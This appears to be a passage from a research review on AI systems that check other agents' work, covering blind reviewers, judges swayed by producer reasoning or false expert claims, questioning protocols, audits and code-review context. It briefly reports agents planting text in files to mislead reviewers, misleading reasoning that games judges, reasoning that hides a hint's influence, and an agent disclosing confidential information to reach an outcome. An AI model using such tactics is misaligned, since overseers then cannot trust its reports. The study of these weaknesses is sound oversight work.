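A reviewer that already knows the proposed answer may look for evidence that fits it. To avoid this, *EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) makes the reviewer produce its own answer first. The system fills in tables about clinical trials of prostate cancer treatments, with 133 columns for each publication.

Two agents fill in the table separately, one by reading the whole publication and the other by searching it page by page. A third agent, the reviewer, then works in two phases. In the first, it extracts the values itself and has no tool that would show it the other agents' answers, so keeping them hidden doesn't depend on the reviewer following an instruction. In the second, after it has given its own answer, it sees both agents' candidate values with their reasoning and cited evidence. It compares these with its own and decides on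 a final value.

A further verifier checks each value against its cited page. It sees both, but is instructed to work out its own answer before comparing, because a number can appear on the page and still be the answer to a different question. For example, a trial report might give the same kind of percentage for two groups of patients.

EviSearch, which takes about five minutes to process a publication, reached 91.70% accuracy, compared with 89.01% for a single pass by the same model. But the searching agent alone reached 92.27%, so the final table was slightly less accurate than the better of the two inputs to the review. Ahuja and colleagues did not test a version in which the reviewer saw the candidates from the start.

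Disagreement between the first two agents proved more useful than the reviewer's final decision. Cells where they disagreed or where the verifier couldn't reproduce the value made up 15.6% of the table and contained 40% of its errors. If a person corrected every error in those cells, accuracy would rise to 95.22%. Checking the same number of randomly chosen cells from the searching agent's table would bring it only to 93.47%.

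*VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to financial and legal analysis. It builds difficult questions with reference answers, and the producer is the agent that writes the reference answer. That agent must support every figure with a word-for-word quotation and check that the quotation concerns the right company, period and unit. A second agent gets the purpose of the analysis, the quotations and a description of each required result, but not the results, and derives everything again. A third agent compares the two versions and reopens the evidence even when they agree, since both could share a mistaken premise. Ordinary code confirms that the quotations appear in the sources and repeats the arithmetic.

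This comparison exposed a fault in 5.9% of the finance candidates and 16.2% of the law candidates, all of which had already passed the earlier checks on quotations and arithmetic. The method uses many tokens, with a median of 24.4 million to construct one task. That total covers finding the material and writing the question as well as checking.

### Recomputing the growth figure

VADE's method fits the sales report well. The reviewer would get the question, the two pages the report cites and an instruction to return annual growth as a percentage, but not the 25% figure or the analyst's working.

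It finds first-year sales of €40 million on one page and second-year sales of $50 million on the other. To compare them it needs a single currency, so it looks up the exchange rate of 1.25 dollars to the euro and converts the first figure:

$$40 \times 1.25 = 50 \qquad \frac{50 - 50}{50} = 0\%$$

Comparing 0% with the report's 25% then leads the reviewer back to the missing conversion. It could still overlook the symbols and divide 50 by 40, as the analyst did. But it has to take both amounts from the pages itself, and it has no finished answer to accept.

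Checking the claims one at a time might not catch the error, because each page supports its own sales figure. A checker like Sauron's would need the claim of 25% growth and both pages together to notice the error.

Repeating the producer's calculation wouldn't help either. If the analyst's code divides 50 by 40, it will give 1.25 every time, even if that is the wrong calculation. Lin, El and colleagues (2026), in *Data Journalist Agent*, built a system that turns datasets into news articles and links each claim to a line of code or a web source. A verifier then reran the code and fetched the sources again, using the system's own trajectory as a guide, and could trace 93% of the claims to evidence. Lin and colleagues stress that this figure measures whether a claim has a trail that someone can check, and that the claim may still be false.

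### What the evidence leaves out

Someone has to select the evidence, and a reviewer that works only from that selection will miss whatever was left out. If the analyst left out the currencies, an independent reviewer would also arrive at 25%, and the agreement would make the wrong answer look more certain. Chen and colleagues report that in one case, from an early version of their method, an independent agent reproduced an answer from the selected evidence even though the full sources supported a better one.

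Reviewers that search for themselves depend less on the evidence the producer selected, but they may not notice that a source is missing. In the antitrust task described earlier, two relevant files were with agents that the lead agent never contacted. A reviewer with the lead agent's files and tool results would find nothing wrong in them. To notice the gap, it would need to know that other agents existed and might hold relevant documents.

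The opposite mistake is to treat a failed search as proof that something doesn't exist. Ahuja and colleagues tried a version of EviSearch that dropped any value its verifier couldn't reproduce, and 53% of the dropped values were correct. They now keep such values and mark them for a person to check. Sauron similarly treats an empty search as showing only that something is absent from the material searched.

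Evidence can also be hard to separate from the producer's account, because producers create files as well as explanations. One Terminal-Bench task asked for the fifth-closest match to a query in a list of documents. Agent-as-a-Verifier checked the answer against the producer's own ranking, which was wrong, and so accepted a wrong answer. A stronger model avoided this mistake. In a database-recovery task, however, both models accepted faulty work after checking it against the database that the producer had repaired. The database was part of the delivered workspace, so it counted as "world" evidence, but it was no more independent of the producer than a written claim of success. An agent could also write text into a file to influence a reviewer, and Sanayei and colleagues warn that such text can still mislead their checks.

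Some faults are in how the producer worked rather than in what it delivered. Under VeriCUA's instructions, the route doesn't matter if the final state is right, so VeriCUA would probably accept the two $24,000 settlements even though one agent had disclosed confidential information to reach them. Sauron could catch the disclosure in the trace if a criterion covered it. A producer's motive is harder to infer from its actions alone, as with Claude Fable 5's repeated training runs.

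Assumptions that nobody wrote down are the hardest to find. The analyst's reasoning never mentioned currency, so hiding that reasoning from the reviewer loses nothing in this case. The reviewer can catch the error only because the sources include the currencies. If the second source gave just "50 million" and the company had switched from reporting in euros to dollars that year, a reviewer that recomputed the figure could easily make the same assumption as the analyst. To catch the error, it would have to ask which currency the number was in or look for another source that specified it.

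## Whether the producer's reasoning informs or persuades the reviewer

The producer's account can help a reviewer, although designs that withhold it are based on the assumption that reviewers judge better without it. If the analyst had written "I'm assuming both figures are in euros", the reviewer would have known what to check. But an account that showed only the division might just have made the reviewer surer of a wrong answer.

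Reasoning informs a reviewer if it helps the reviewer tell sound work from faulty work. It merely persuades if it makes the reviewer accept more sound and faulty work alike. Overall accuracy can fail to distinguish these effects when most of the work is sound.

Reasoning contains information that answers leave out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studied open reasoning models that had received misleading hints. In 55.4% of the cases where a model's reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence, its answer did not. In 11.8% of the cases where a hint had an influence, neither acknowledged it.

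### Judging answers with and without the reasoning

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) directly tested how seeing a model's reasoning affects a judge. A producer model answered 500 questions from each of four datasets, writing out its reasoning before each answer. A judge model then judged whether each answer was correct. In one condition it saw only the question and answer, and in the other it also saw the reasoning. The judge had no sources or tools, so it could rely only on its own knowledge.

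The questions in Natural Questions are about single facts, and those in HotpotQA require combining several facts. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and MATH-500 of competition problems. The main producer was Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Tu and colleagues classed three of the ten judges (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) as strong and the other seven, open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, as weak.

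On Natural Questions, only 23.2% of the producer's answers were correct. The paper gives each judge's errors as shares of all answers, so they need converting. When Qwen3-8B judged with the reasoning in view, for example, the wrong answers it accepted made up 65.8% of all answers. Since 76.8% of all answers were wrong, its false-pass rate was

$$\frac{65.8}{76.8} \approx 86\%$$

The table shows the other error figures converted in the same way. Each cell gives the result for the answer alone, then for the answer with the reasoning.

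| Judge | Agreement with the truth | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.2% → 33.2% | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 79.4% → 52.8% | 19% → 57% | 25% → 15% |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% → 74.0% | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.4% → 76.2% | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% → 84.0% | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |

The reasoning persuaded Qwen3-8B, which accepted more answers, both right and wrong, after seeing it. All seven weak judges agreed less with the truth when they saw the reasoning. One question asked who the girl in Green Day's video for "21 Guns" was. The producer's reasoning put the song on the wrong album, then built a consistent story around a fan with the wrong name. Each step seemed to follow from the one before, so a judge that didn't know the answer had little reason to object. *Transparency Disclosures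 for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) points out that biased reasoning can mislead a monitor even when it isn't intended to.

The producer's reasoning improved Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a reviewer only if a false pass does much more harm than a false alarm. With the reasoning, its false passes fell from 29% to 8%, and the share of its accepted answers that were correct rose from 49% to 69%. But it also began to reject almost half of the correct answers. This did little harm to its accuracy on Natural Questions, where a judge that rejected everything would score 76.8%. If half of the answers had been correct and its error rates had stayed the same, the reasoning would have lowered its accuracy from 81% to 74%.

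Some of those rejections may have meant only that the judge was unsure, because the judges could say only "certain" or "uncertain", and "uncertain" counted as a rejection. Reasoning can also give a judge good grounds for doubt. When the producer was asked what year Toyota first came to the United States, it answered 1958 but noted in its reasoning that some sources might give 1957, the correct answer.

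The results on HotpotQA, where 26.6% of the answers were correct, support the same conclusion. Qwen3-8B's false passes rose from 46% to 73%. GPT-4o's false passes fell from 21% to 16%, but its rejections of correct answers rose from 21% to 38%.

### Why easy questions flatter a lenient judge

Seeing the reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's agreement with the truth on GSM8K from 75.2% to 94.6%, but this doesn't show that it became a much better judge. It accepted 99.0% of the answers, and a judge that accepted all of them would have scored 94.0%, because the producer had answered that share of the questions correctly.

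Of the 500 answers, 470 were correct and 30 were wrong. Without the reasoning, Qwen3-8B rejected 112 correct answers and accepted 12 wrong ones. With the reasoning, it rejected one correct answer but accepted 26 wrong ones. It gained 111 correct verdicts and lost 14, so its score went up even though it caught hardly any errors.

The effect of the mix of answers is clearer on MATH-500. On the full set, where 84.8% of the answers were correct, showing Qwen3-8B the reasoning raised its agreement with the truth from 85.0% to 86.6%. On a balanced set that Tu and colleagues made from 70 correct and 70 incorrect answers, agreement fell from 67.9% to 57.9%, and the judge accepted 84% of the wrong answers.

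Developers could easily make this mistake with their own reviewers. A good producer is usually right, so showing its reasoning to the reviewer may raise the reviewer's measured accuracy while making the reviewer useless for catching errors.

### What makes reasoning persuasive

Sonnet 4.5's gain on Natural Questions also depended on which model had produced the answers. When it judged answers from the larger Qwen3-14B, its verdicts matched the truth 77.2% of the time with or without the reasoning. Seeing the reasoning lowered that rate from 73.0% to 70.4% for answers from Qwen3-32B, and from 90.0% to 55.8% for answers from DeepSeek-V3.1, which answered 46.4% of the questions correctly. With DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 accepted 63% of the wrong answers, up from 12%, and GPT-4o's false-pass rate rose from 17% to 87%.

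Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning looks plausible and well structured even when it is wrong, though they did not test this. If so, reviewers that read the producer's reasoning will find stronger producers' work harder to judge. Using a larger reviewer may not help. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Aiello (2026) found that seven open models often abandoned their own judgement after seeing a dissenting model's answer and explanation, and that small models could resist this influence as well as larger ones could.

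To find out what the judges were reacting to, Tu and colleagues first disrupted the fluency of the reasoning by inserting four true but irrelevant statements, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. They then made some of the statements false, for example by changing 365 days to 100. The answers stayed the same, and 44.8% of them were correct. The table gives the share of answers each judge accepted when the statements came at the start of the reasoning.

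| Judge | Answer only | Original reasoning | Four true statements added | One of the four made false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0% | 91.0% | 61.0% | 58.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.8% | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 48.6% | 18.4% | 13.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2% | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

A sentence about the Earth's orbit made most judges far more likely to reject the answer, although it has no bearing on whether the answer is correct. DeepSeek-V3.1 then accepted only 1% of the answers, so it must have rejected nearly all of the correct ones. The strong judges were therefore also reacting to how the reasoning read. Falsehoods usually lowered acceptance further, but by much less than irrelevance did, and adding more of them had no consistent effect. For most judges, the same statements lowered acceptance less when they came at the end of the reasoning. GPT-4o, for example,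 accepted 39.2% of the answers in that case.

In another test, a model judged its own answers right after giving them, and a separate copy of the model judged them too. Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4% of its own answers. The separate copy accepted 61.7% when it saw the reasoning and 53.7% when it did not. This suggests that a new session does little to reduce a reviewer's leniency if the reviewer still sees the reasoning, but the evidence is thin because Qwen3-32B did not show this pattern.

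All of this reasoning came from producers that were only trying to answer. Misleading reasoning can raise false passes much further, as *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found with judges of web agents.

Tu and colleagues' judges also had to give their verdicts immediately, without reasoning first and with nothing to check the producer's answer against. A reviewer that can open the files might be less easily swayed by the producer's reasoning.

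### A false verdict against the judge's own evidence

In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested judges that could check an agent's results with tools such as database queries or web searches. Four models each judged about 980 completed agent runs on tasks involving files, databases, web research, command-line work and software repair. The judges also had the full record of each run. Tests supplied with the tasks established which runs had succeeded.

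Each judge assessed every run three times, and Brown and colleagues took the majority verdict. They then had the judge assess the run three more times with one sentence added to its instructions. In that sentence, they claimed, without giving evidence, that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and confidently reached the opposite verdict.

| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy without the sentence | Accuracy with it |
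|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38% | 65% | 76.3% | 62.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28% | 42% | 70.5% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24% | 46% | 72.1% | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 33% | 74.7% | 75.1% |

Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without the sentence and the least accurate with it. Sonnet 4.6 was swayed least, but this may be partly because it was judging its own runs in two of the five datasets. On the other three, the sentence overturned 21% of its correct verdicts.

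In one run, an agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. Without the false verdict, the judge confirmed all 200 rows were there, checked several fields and passed the run with a confidence of 0.99. With the false verdict, it made similar checks and again found all 200 rows. It noted that this conflicted with the expert's claim, counted again, and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success. But it failed the run, explaining, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

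The judge even listed the expert's verdict as evidence. VeriCUA requires two contradicting checks to fail a run, so that verdict alone would not have been enough.

A panel of three models, including Opus 4.7 itself, decided the cause of each overturned verdict by majority vote. For the two Claude judges, between two-thirds and three-quarters of these verdicts were cases like the database migration, where the judge reached the right conclusion and then gave it up. The smaller judges more often stopped investigating early or invented support for the expert's verdict.

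The Claude judges were also more likely to give way when they had investigated for longer. Brown and colleagues conclude that telling a judge to look harder won't fix the problem. The data don't quite show this, because the judges chose how long to investigate and may have spent more time on the difficult cases, where they were easier to sway.

A producer's account would probably have a weaker effect than this expert did. In a separate test by Brown and colleagues, Sonnet 4.6 marked which errors from a fixed list appeared in a failed run, after a cue claimed that all of them did. It marked 80% of the categories it had previously left unmarked when the cue was attributed to a domain expert, but only 38% when it was attributed to an earlier model judge. In another version, the figure was 77% when the cue was in the judge's instructions and 43% when the same cue appeared as an agent's message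 at the end of the run.

Producers usually claim success, and on four of the five datasets a false claim of success overturned fewer correct verdicts than a false claim of failure. On file tasks, for instance, false claims of success overturned 18% of correct verdicts, compared with 50% for false claims of failure. The exception was software repair, where the figures were 36% and 21%. The judges read the producer's own messages in both conditions, so the experiment can't show how much those messages had already influenced them.

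Even a note from someone who admitted to only skimming the run, but thought the agent might not have finished, overturned about one in ten correct verdicts. Real pipelines can contain similar cues by accident. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines one of them, a previous judge's score left in the metadata that the next judge reads. People are susceptible too. In a trial that Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin report in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, human experts followed an AI agent's randomly assigned preference on 86% of analytical decisions.

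When Brown and colleagues warned Sonnet 4.6 that any earlier verdict in its input might be unreliable and told it to reach its own conclusion, the share of correct verdicts overturned in that test fell from 18% to 5%. But the share of wrong verdicts corrected also fell, from 30% to 12%, and whoever wrote the warning knew what kind of cue to expect. Requiring the judge to cite evidence for every criterion lowered the 18% only to 16%. *Who Makes the Decision?* (2026), a study of a pipeline that monitors cryptocurrency transactions, cites earlier evidence that instructions to ignore an anchor don't remove its effect, so it changes the pipeline's structure instead of the prompt.

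None of these judges is among the strongest models of late 2026. Newer models seem to have related weaknesses, but the evidence doesn't come from tests of reviewers reading a producer's reasoning. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) measured an anchoring effect of 24 to 26 percentage points in Claude Opus 5 when it worked as a search agent. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models wrote programs to check agents' work, and GPT-6 Astra did best. Every model was better at rejecting faulty work (79% to 96%) than at accepting valid work (21% to 70%). If newer reviewers mostly err by rejecting sound work, a producer's explanation might help them by showing why an unexpected solution is valid.

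### Questioning the producer

A reviewer that only reads an argument sees only what the producer chose to include. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) also let the reviewer ask questions. They call the procedure Prover-Verifier Deliberation, after a branch of computer science theory in which a powerful prover must convince a weaker verifier by answering its challenges.

The producer picks an answer to a multiple-choice question and justifies it in one sentence. It then breaks its argument into three to five claims that the reviewer can check separately, and adds a short explanation. The reviewer sees all of this, but not the producer's private reasoning. It can accept the argument, reject it because of a clear flaw, or challenge the claim that looks weakest. If challenged, the producer must defend the claim or change its answer. An exchange that reaches the limit, usually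 twelve reviewer turns, counts as a rejection. The system treats an answer as reliable only if the reviewer accepts it and the producer never changed it.

In the theory, if a false claim's chance of surviving each round is at most $q$, its chance of surviving $T$ rounds is at most $q^T$. With $q = 0.5$, the chance of surviving five rounds is at most about 3%. Sedoc and colleagues don't claim this guarantee for language models, which may miss the same flaw every time.

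They tested the procedure on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The last two columns of the table below are derived from their published accuracy and acceptance figures.

| Producer and reviewer | Answers accepted | Accepted answers that were correct | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers not accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52% | 16% |
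| Same pair, at least one challenge required | 65% | 89.9% | 33% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 5% | 46% |

Haiku 4.5 accepted half of the wrong answers when it could accept immediately, and a third when it had to ask a question first. GPT-5.4-mini accepted very few wrong answers, but it also didn't accept nearly half of the correct ones. These figures don't show whether the argument helped, because Sedoc and colleagues did not have the same reviewers judge the answers without it.

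Checking whether Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answer eight times did slightly better than the version with a required challenge. All eight answers agreed on 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those answers were correct. However, questioning caught some errors that this check missed. The reviewer declined to accept 8 of the 12 wrong choices on which all eight answers agreed.

The procedure can also backfire when the reviewer knows too little. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of expert questions, only 15.2% of the answers that Haiku 4.5 accepted from Sonnet 4.6 were correct, compared with about 22% of those it didn't accept. Sedoc and colleagues think Haiku challenged claims it partly recognised and accepted those it couldn't evaluate. With GPT-5.5 as producer and Gemini 3.1 Pro as reviewer, accepted answers were again more likely to be correct, at 59.0% compared with 31.0% of the rest.

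The procedure assumes that the producer honestly defends its best answer. The analyst in the sales example did, but the reviewer would still have to challenge the right claim. The analyst's claims would be the two sales figures and the division. Challenging either sales figure might send the analyst back to the source, where the currency symbol is, but challenging the division would achieve nothing.

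### Auditing some of the producer's reasons

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, replace most of the producer's argument with claims that software can check, and check only some of them. In their experiment, one GPT-4.1 agent plays a trader who proposes financial positions, and another plays a risk manager who approves or rejects them. The trader fills in four fields: the purpose of the trade, whether its risk is within the limit, whether its exposure to price changes is within bounds, and how confident the trader is. The trader also adds an explanation, typically 17 or 18 words. The risk manager audits a random share of proposals, checking between one and four of the fields against the truth.

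The idea is that the threat of an audit makes lying unprofitable. Suppose the trader gains $V$ if a forbidden trade gets through and loses $L$ if an audit exposes it. If the chance of exposure is $p$, and a lie costs no more to write than the truth, lying doesn't pay when

$$(1-p)V - pL \le 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p \ge \frac{V}{V+L}$$

With a gain of 1 and a loss of 2, the chance of exposure must be at least one in three.

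Half of the proposals were close to the limits but within them, so the risk manager should have approved them. With the four fields filled in, it approved more than 96% of these. When the trader sent only the proposed trade, it approved about 9% without audits and none when every proposal was audited. Fewer than 1% of all approved trades broke the rules.

This is much weaker support for auditing than it seems. The risk manager's rules required it to reject borderline proposals that lacked checkable claims, so the sharp drop in approvals is largely a result of the design. Approval also stayed above 96% and bad approvals stayed below 1% when there were no audits.

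Deterrence also does not easily explain the low rate of bad approvals. In the tests of different incentives, the risk manager audited 30% of proposals, so the chance of exposure was at most 30%. By the formula, the expected return from lying should still have been slightly positive with a gain of 1 and a loss of 2, and much higher with a gain of 2 and a loss of 1, where the threshold is two in three. Yet bad trades made up just 0.2% and 0.4% of approvals. GPT-4.1 may have made little attempt to exploit the rules.

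Checking one random field worked about as well as checking all four. Bad trades made up 0.6% of approvals with one field checked and 1.0% with all four, a difference within the noise. Bańka and Chudziak did not test a trader that explained itself only in ordinary prose, so their results don't show how much of the benefit came from checkable fields and how much from more information.

A required field for the currency of each sales figure could have exposed the analyst's error, if someone had thought to include it. The threat of an audit would not have prevented the error, because the analyst didn't know anything was wrong. Auditing 30% of reports would catch an honest mistake like this at most 30% of the time, and less often if the reviewer checked only some of the fields.

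## Whether more background material helps or distracts: evidence from code review

A reviewer may do worse with more to read, even if none of the extra material defends the producer's answer. Code review is a good way to test this because an experimenter can show the same change alone, with the file it belongs to, or with all of the project's files.

Reviewers can spot some faults only by looking beyond the changed lines. Suppose a change makes a function return an empty result instead of an error when it can't find a customer. The changed lines may look fine, but code elsewhere in the repository that relies on the error will now fail. In *AACR-Bench*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had engineers label how much context a reviewer would need to make each of 1,505 valid comments. The changed lines were enough for 754 of them, 518 required the rest of the file, and 233 required further context,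 such as other files or the description of the pull request.

### A benchmark where context lowered the scores

Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, collected 350 pull requests from 65 open-source projects, along with the comments that human reviewers had written on them. Kumar classed 232 of the pull requests as having issues visible in the changed lines, 75 as needing other code in the same file, and 43 as involving files that depend on the changed ones. Eight models then reviewed 100 of the pull requests in three settings:

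- The change alone took about 2,000 tokens. Despite the name, this setting also included a summary of the main changes, written by a language model.
- The second setting added excerpts of surrounding code, for a total of about 2,200 tokens.
- The third added outlines of the project's tests, for a total of about 2,500 tokens.

When shown only the code change, the models found 21% to 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised, according to the results table (the abstract gives 15% to 31%). The scores below combine several measures, including the share of issues found and the share of comments that were made up.

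| Model | Change alone | With surrounding code | With tests as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.190 | 0.135 | 0.122 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.181 | 0.132 | 0.118 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.172 | 0.129 | 0.126 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.170 | 0.125 | 0.135 |
| GPT-4o | 0.134 | 0.110 | 0.090 |
| Mistral Small | 0.131 | 0.080 | 0.091 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.110 | 0.095 | 0.093 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.088 | 0.071 | 0.065 |

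Every model scored lower with context than without it. Kumar says the scores fell at each step, but both Mistral models scored slightly higher when the tests were added. Adding the surrounding code accounted for most of the drop, lowering the average from 0.147 to 0.110.

Kumar's explanation is attention dilution, the theory that a model can't keep its attention on changed lines when they appear in one block of text with unchanged code. The best evidence for this comes from the pull requests that needed other code in the same file. These should have gained most from the surrounding code, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on them fell from 0.22 to 0.10.

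### Other explanations for the drop

Earlier work on dilution studied long inputs, but these prompts were all short and differed by only about 500 tokens. Kumar accepts that length alone can't explain the drop and attributes it to how models handle the added content. But the experiment did not measure attention, and several features of its design could also have caused the drop.

The surrounding code came from the version before the change. A reviewer therefore saw the new lines next to an old copy of the same function, and might have reported a fault that the change had already fixed.

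The added code may also have pushed part of the change out of the prompt. According to Kumar's appendix, code from the changed files gets 400 to 800 tokens, but the whole prompt grew by only about 200 tokens. Space was already tight, since the prompt showed at most four changed files and the median pull request changed six.

The labels are also less informative than they seem. When shown only the change, Sonnet 4.6 scored higher on the pull requests labeled as needing the surrounding code (0.22) than on those labeled as not needing it (0.18). Kumar based the labels on where human reviewers had placed their comments, which may not show what those reviewers needed to read.

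A more general problem is that Kumar counts an issue only if a human reviewer wrote it down. Of the 1,505 comments in Zhang and colleagues' study, all checked by engineers, 391 came from the original human reviews and the other 1,114 were new comments from AI reviewers. By this count, the human reviews contained only about a quarter of the valid comments. Even the longer list is probably incomplete, because 1,027 of the 1,145 issues found by the six AI models were each found by only one model.

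If context helps a reviewer notice a real fault that no human mentioned, Kumar's scoring gives the reviewer no credit for it. The instructions asked for four to six issues per pull request, so that fault might also take the place of one that would have counted.

### A study where selected context helped

Sun, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation*, found that context improved reviews. They used 1,438 small changes to Go programs, each with a human comment and the revision that followed. DeepSeek-V3 listed every issue it could find in a change. Another model, CodeReviewer, then revised the code separately for each listed issue, and the review succeeded if any of these revisions exactly matched the human one. This test is strict, since even when CodeReviewer worked from the human comments, its revisions matched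 only 36.1% of the time.

The reviewer could get three kinds of context: neighbouring code (the rest of the function around the change), definitions and other uses of the names in the changed lines, and similar code from other files that developers had changed at the same time. For comparison, one version of the reviewer got random passages from those files.

| Context | Lines added | Comments per review | Successful reviews |
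|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.1 | 21.8% |
| Random code | 149 | 3.9 | 23.0% |
| Neighbouring code | 67 | 3.7 | 23.6% |
| Definitions and uses | 81 | 3.7 | 23.7% |
| Similar code | 83 | 3.9 | 24.0% |
| Neighbouring code, definitions and uses | 135 | 3.9 | 24.9% |
| Neighbouring and similar code | 149 | 4.1 | 25.6% |
| All three | 216 | 4.3 | 24.9% |

Adding random code produced about a third of the best gain. This may be partly because it led the reviewer to write more comments, which gave more chances to succeed with no penalty for false alarms. But the choice of code also mattered. Neighbouring code with definitions and uses led to the same number of comments as random code, from slightly fewer lines, and scored almost two points higher.

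In one case, a new function used an outdated version of a programming interface. The reviewer suggested only a routine check that an item exists before deleting it when it saw just the change. When the reviewer also saw similar code from another file that used the newer version, it pointed out the mismatch.

Using all three kinds of context was slightly worse than using the best two. In one project, the reviewer with two kinds noticed that a call should have said "tls" instead of "http", but it missed this when it also saw definitions and uses. This looks like the distraction Kumar describes. However, with shorter instructions, all three kinds gave the best result, so the ideal amount of context also depends on the prompt.

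Context could also make the reviewer too accepting. In another case, the top comment from the reviewer without context correctly pointed out that the code no longer checked for an error. The reviewer with context wrote four comments that only justified the change. Sun and colleagues therefore pooled both reviewers' comments, which raised the success rate to 28.0%, with an average of 7.2 comments per review.

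Running the reviewer twice without context and pooling the results raised the number of successes from 314 to 353, so a second attempt helps even when the context doesn't change. A single run with the best context had 368 successes, more than the two runs without it, which is good evidence that the context itself helped. Pooling one run of each kind raised the total to about 403, but it is less clear that the pair needed a run without context, because Sun and colleagues did not try pooling two runs that both had it.

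They then cut the pooled list to about three comments per review and kept nearly all the successes. The cut removed comments that led CodeReviewer to make no revision, or the same revision as an earlier comment. This makes the result less impressive, because CodeReviewer also did the scoring, so such cuts could not remove a success.

### When a search retrieves the wrong code

The Go study looked for similar code only in files that had changed together. Zhang and colleagues searched whole repositories in ten programming languages and gave the reviewer the top three passages. One search ranked passages by the words they shared with the change, and the other by similarity of meaning.

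They report that the word search lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 by 31% and greatly improved DeepSeek-V3.2's. This appears to be a labelling error. A separate table gives Claude's recall for comments that needed only the change, the file, or something further. Averaging these according to the number of comments of each kind gives its overall recall:

$$\frac{754 \times 46.68 + 518 \times 41.31 + 233 \times 38.63}{1505} \approx 43.6\%$$

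The main table lists 35.75% for Claude and 43.59% for GPT-5.2. The same check shows that the word-search results for the other four models are also in the wrong rows. The table below matches each F1 score to the correct model.

| Model | No retrieved code | Word search | Search by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% | 14.6% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.7% | 10.0% | 8.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16.0% | 15.6% | 15.6% |
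| GPT-5.2 | 12.2% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 14.0% | 14.7% | 14.4% |

Retrieved code changed F1 by no more than about a point. It did not reliably help even with the 233 comments that needed context beyond the file. Claude made 38.6% of these comments with or without the word search, and GPT-5.2's share fell from 42.9% to 40.3% when the search was added.

The searches probably often returned irrelevant code. For a change to a Russian translation file, the word search found code for moving through a menu with the arrow keys and two lines that load other files. Claude still noticed an inconsistent name in the change. Zhang and colleagues say that in other cases, irrelevant code led models to report faults that weren't there.

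One of Zhang and colleagues' examples doesn't support this. Claude Code warned that a Python check for the letters "cha" would pass even when the letters were absent. The researchers marked the warning as wrong and suggested that irrelevant code can lead a model to such mistakes. But the warning was correct, because the function used in the check returns −1 when it finds nothing, and Python treats −1 as true.

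### Limiting what an agent fetches

An agent that searches the repository itself can decide what it needs, but it can also collect too much. *OpenCodeReview* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) limits how much it collects by assigning a separate agent to each changed file. Each agent can read at most 500 lines at a time, and a search returns at most 100 matches. The agent can look at other files but may comment only on the one it was assigned.

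A final filter receives only the code change and the agent's comments, which makes it a small example of restricted review. It deletes comments that the change contradicts but keeps any comment about code outside the change, because the agent may have had good evidence for it. The filter therefore can't catch a false claim about another file.

Li and colleagues compared OpenCodeReview with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on AACR-Bench, which several of them had helped to build.

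| Model and system | Precision | Recall | F1 | Tokens per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, OpenCodeReview | 33.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 385,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 7.2% | 28.9% | 11.6% | 5,664,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, OpenCodeReview | 37.8% | 11.7% | 17.9% | 352,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 15.9% | 12.7% | 14.1% | 2,062,000 |
| GPT-5.5, OpenCodeReview | 32.1% | 15.5% | 21.0% | 422,000 |
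| GPT-5.5, Codex | 27.8% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 525,000 |

With Opus 4.6, Claude Code found more of the listed issues than OpenCodeReview but made 5,980 comments, compared with OpenCodeReview's 889. Whether the limits are worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed fault does and how much time it takes to read a false alarm. OpenCodeReview did better than Codex mostly because it found more issues, and it used only slightly fewer tokens. Assigning an agent to every file may explain that better than the limits do. Li and colleagues did not test the parts of their system separately, so it is unclear how much the limits or the filter contributed.

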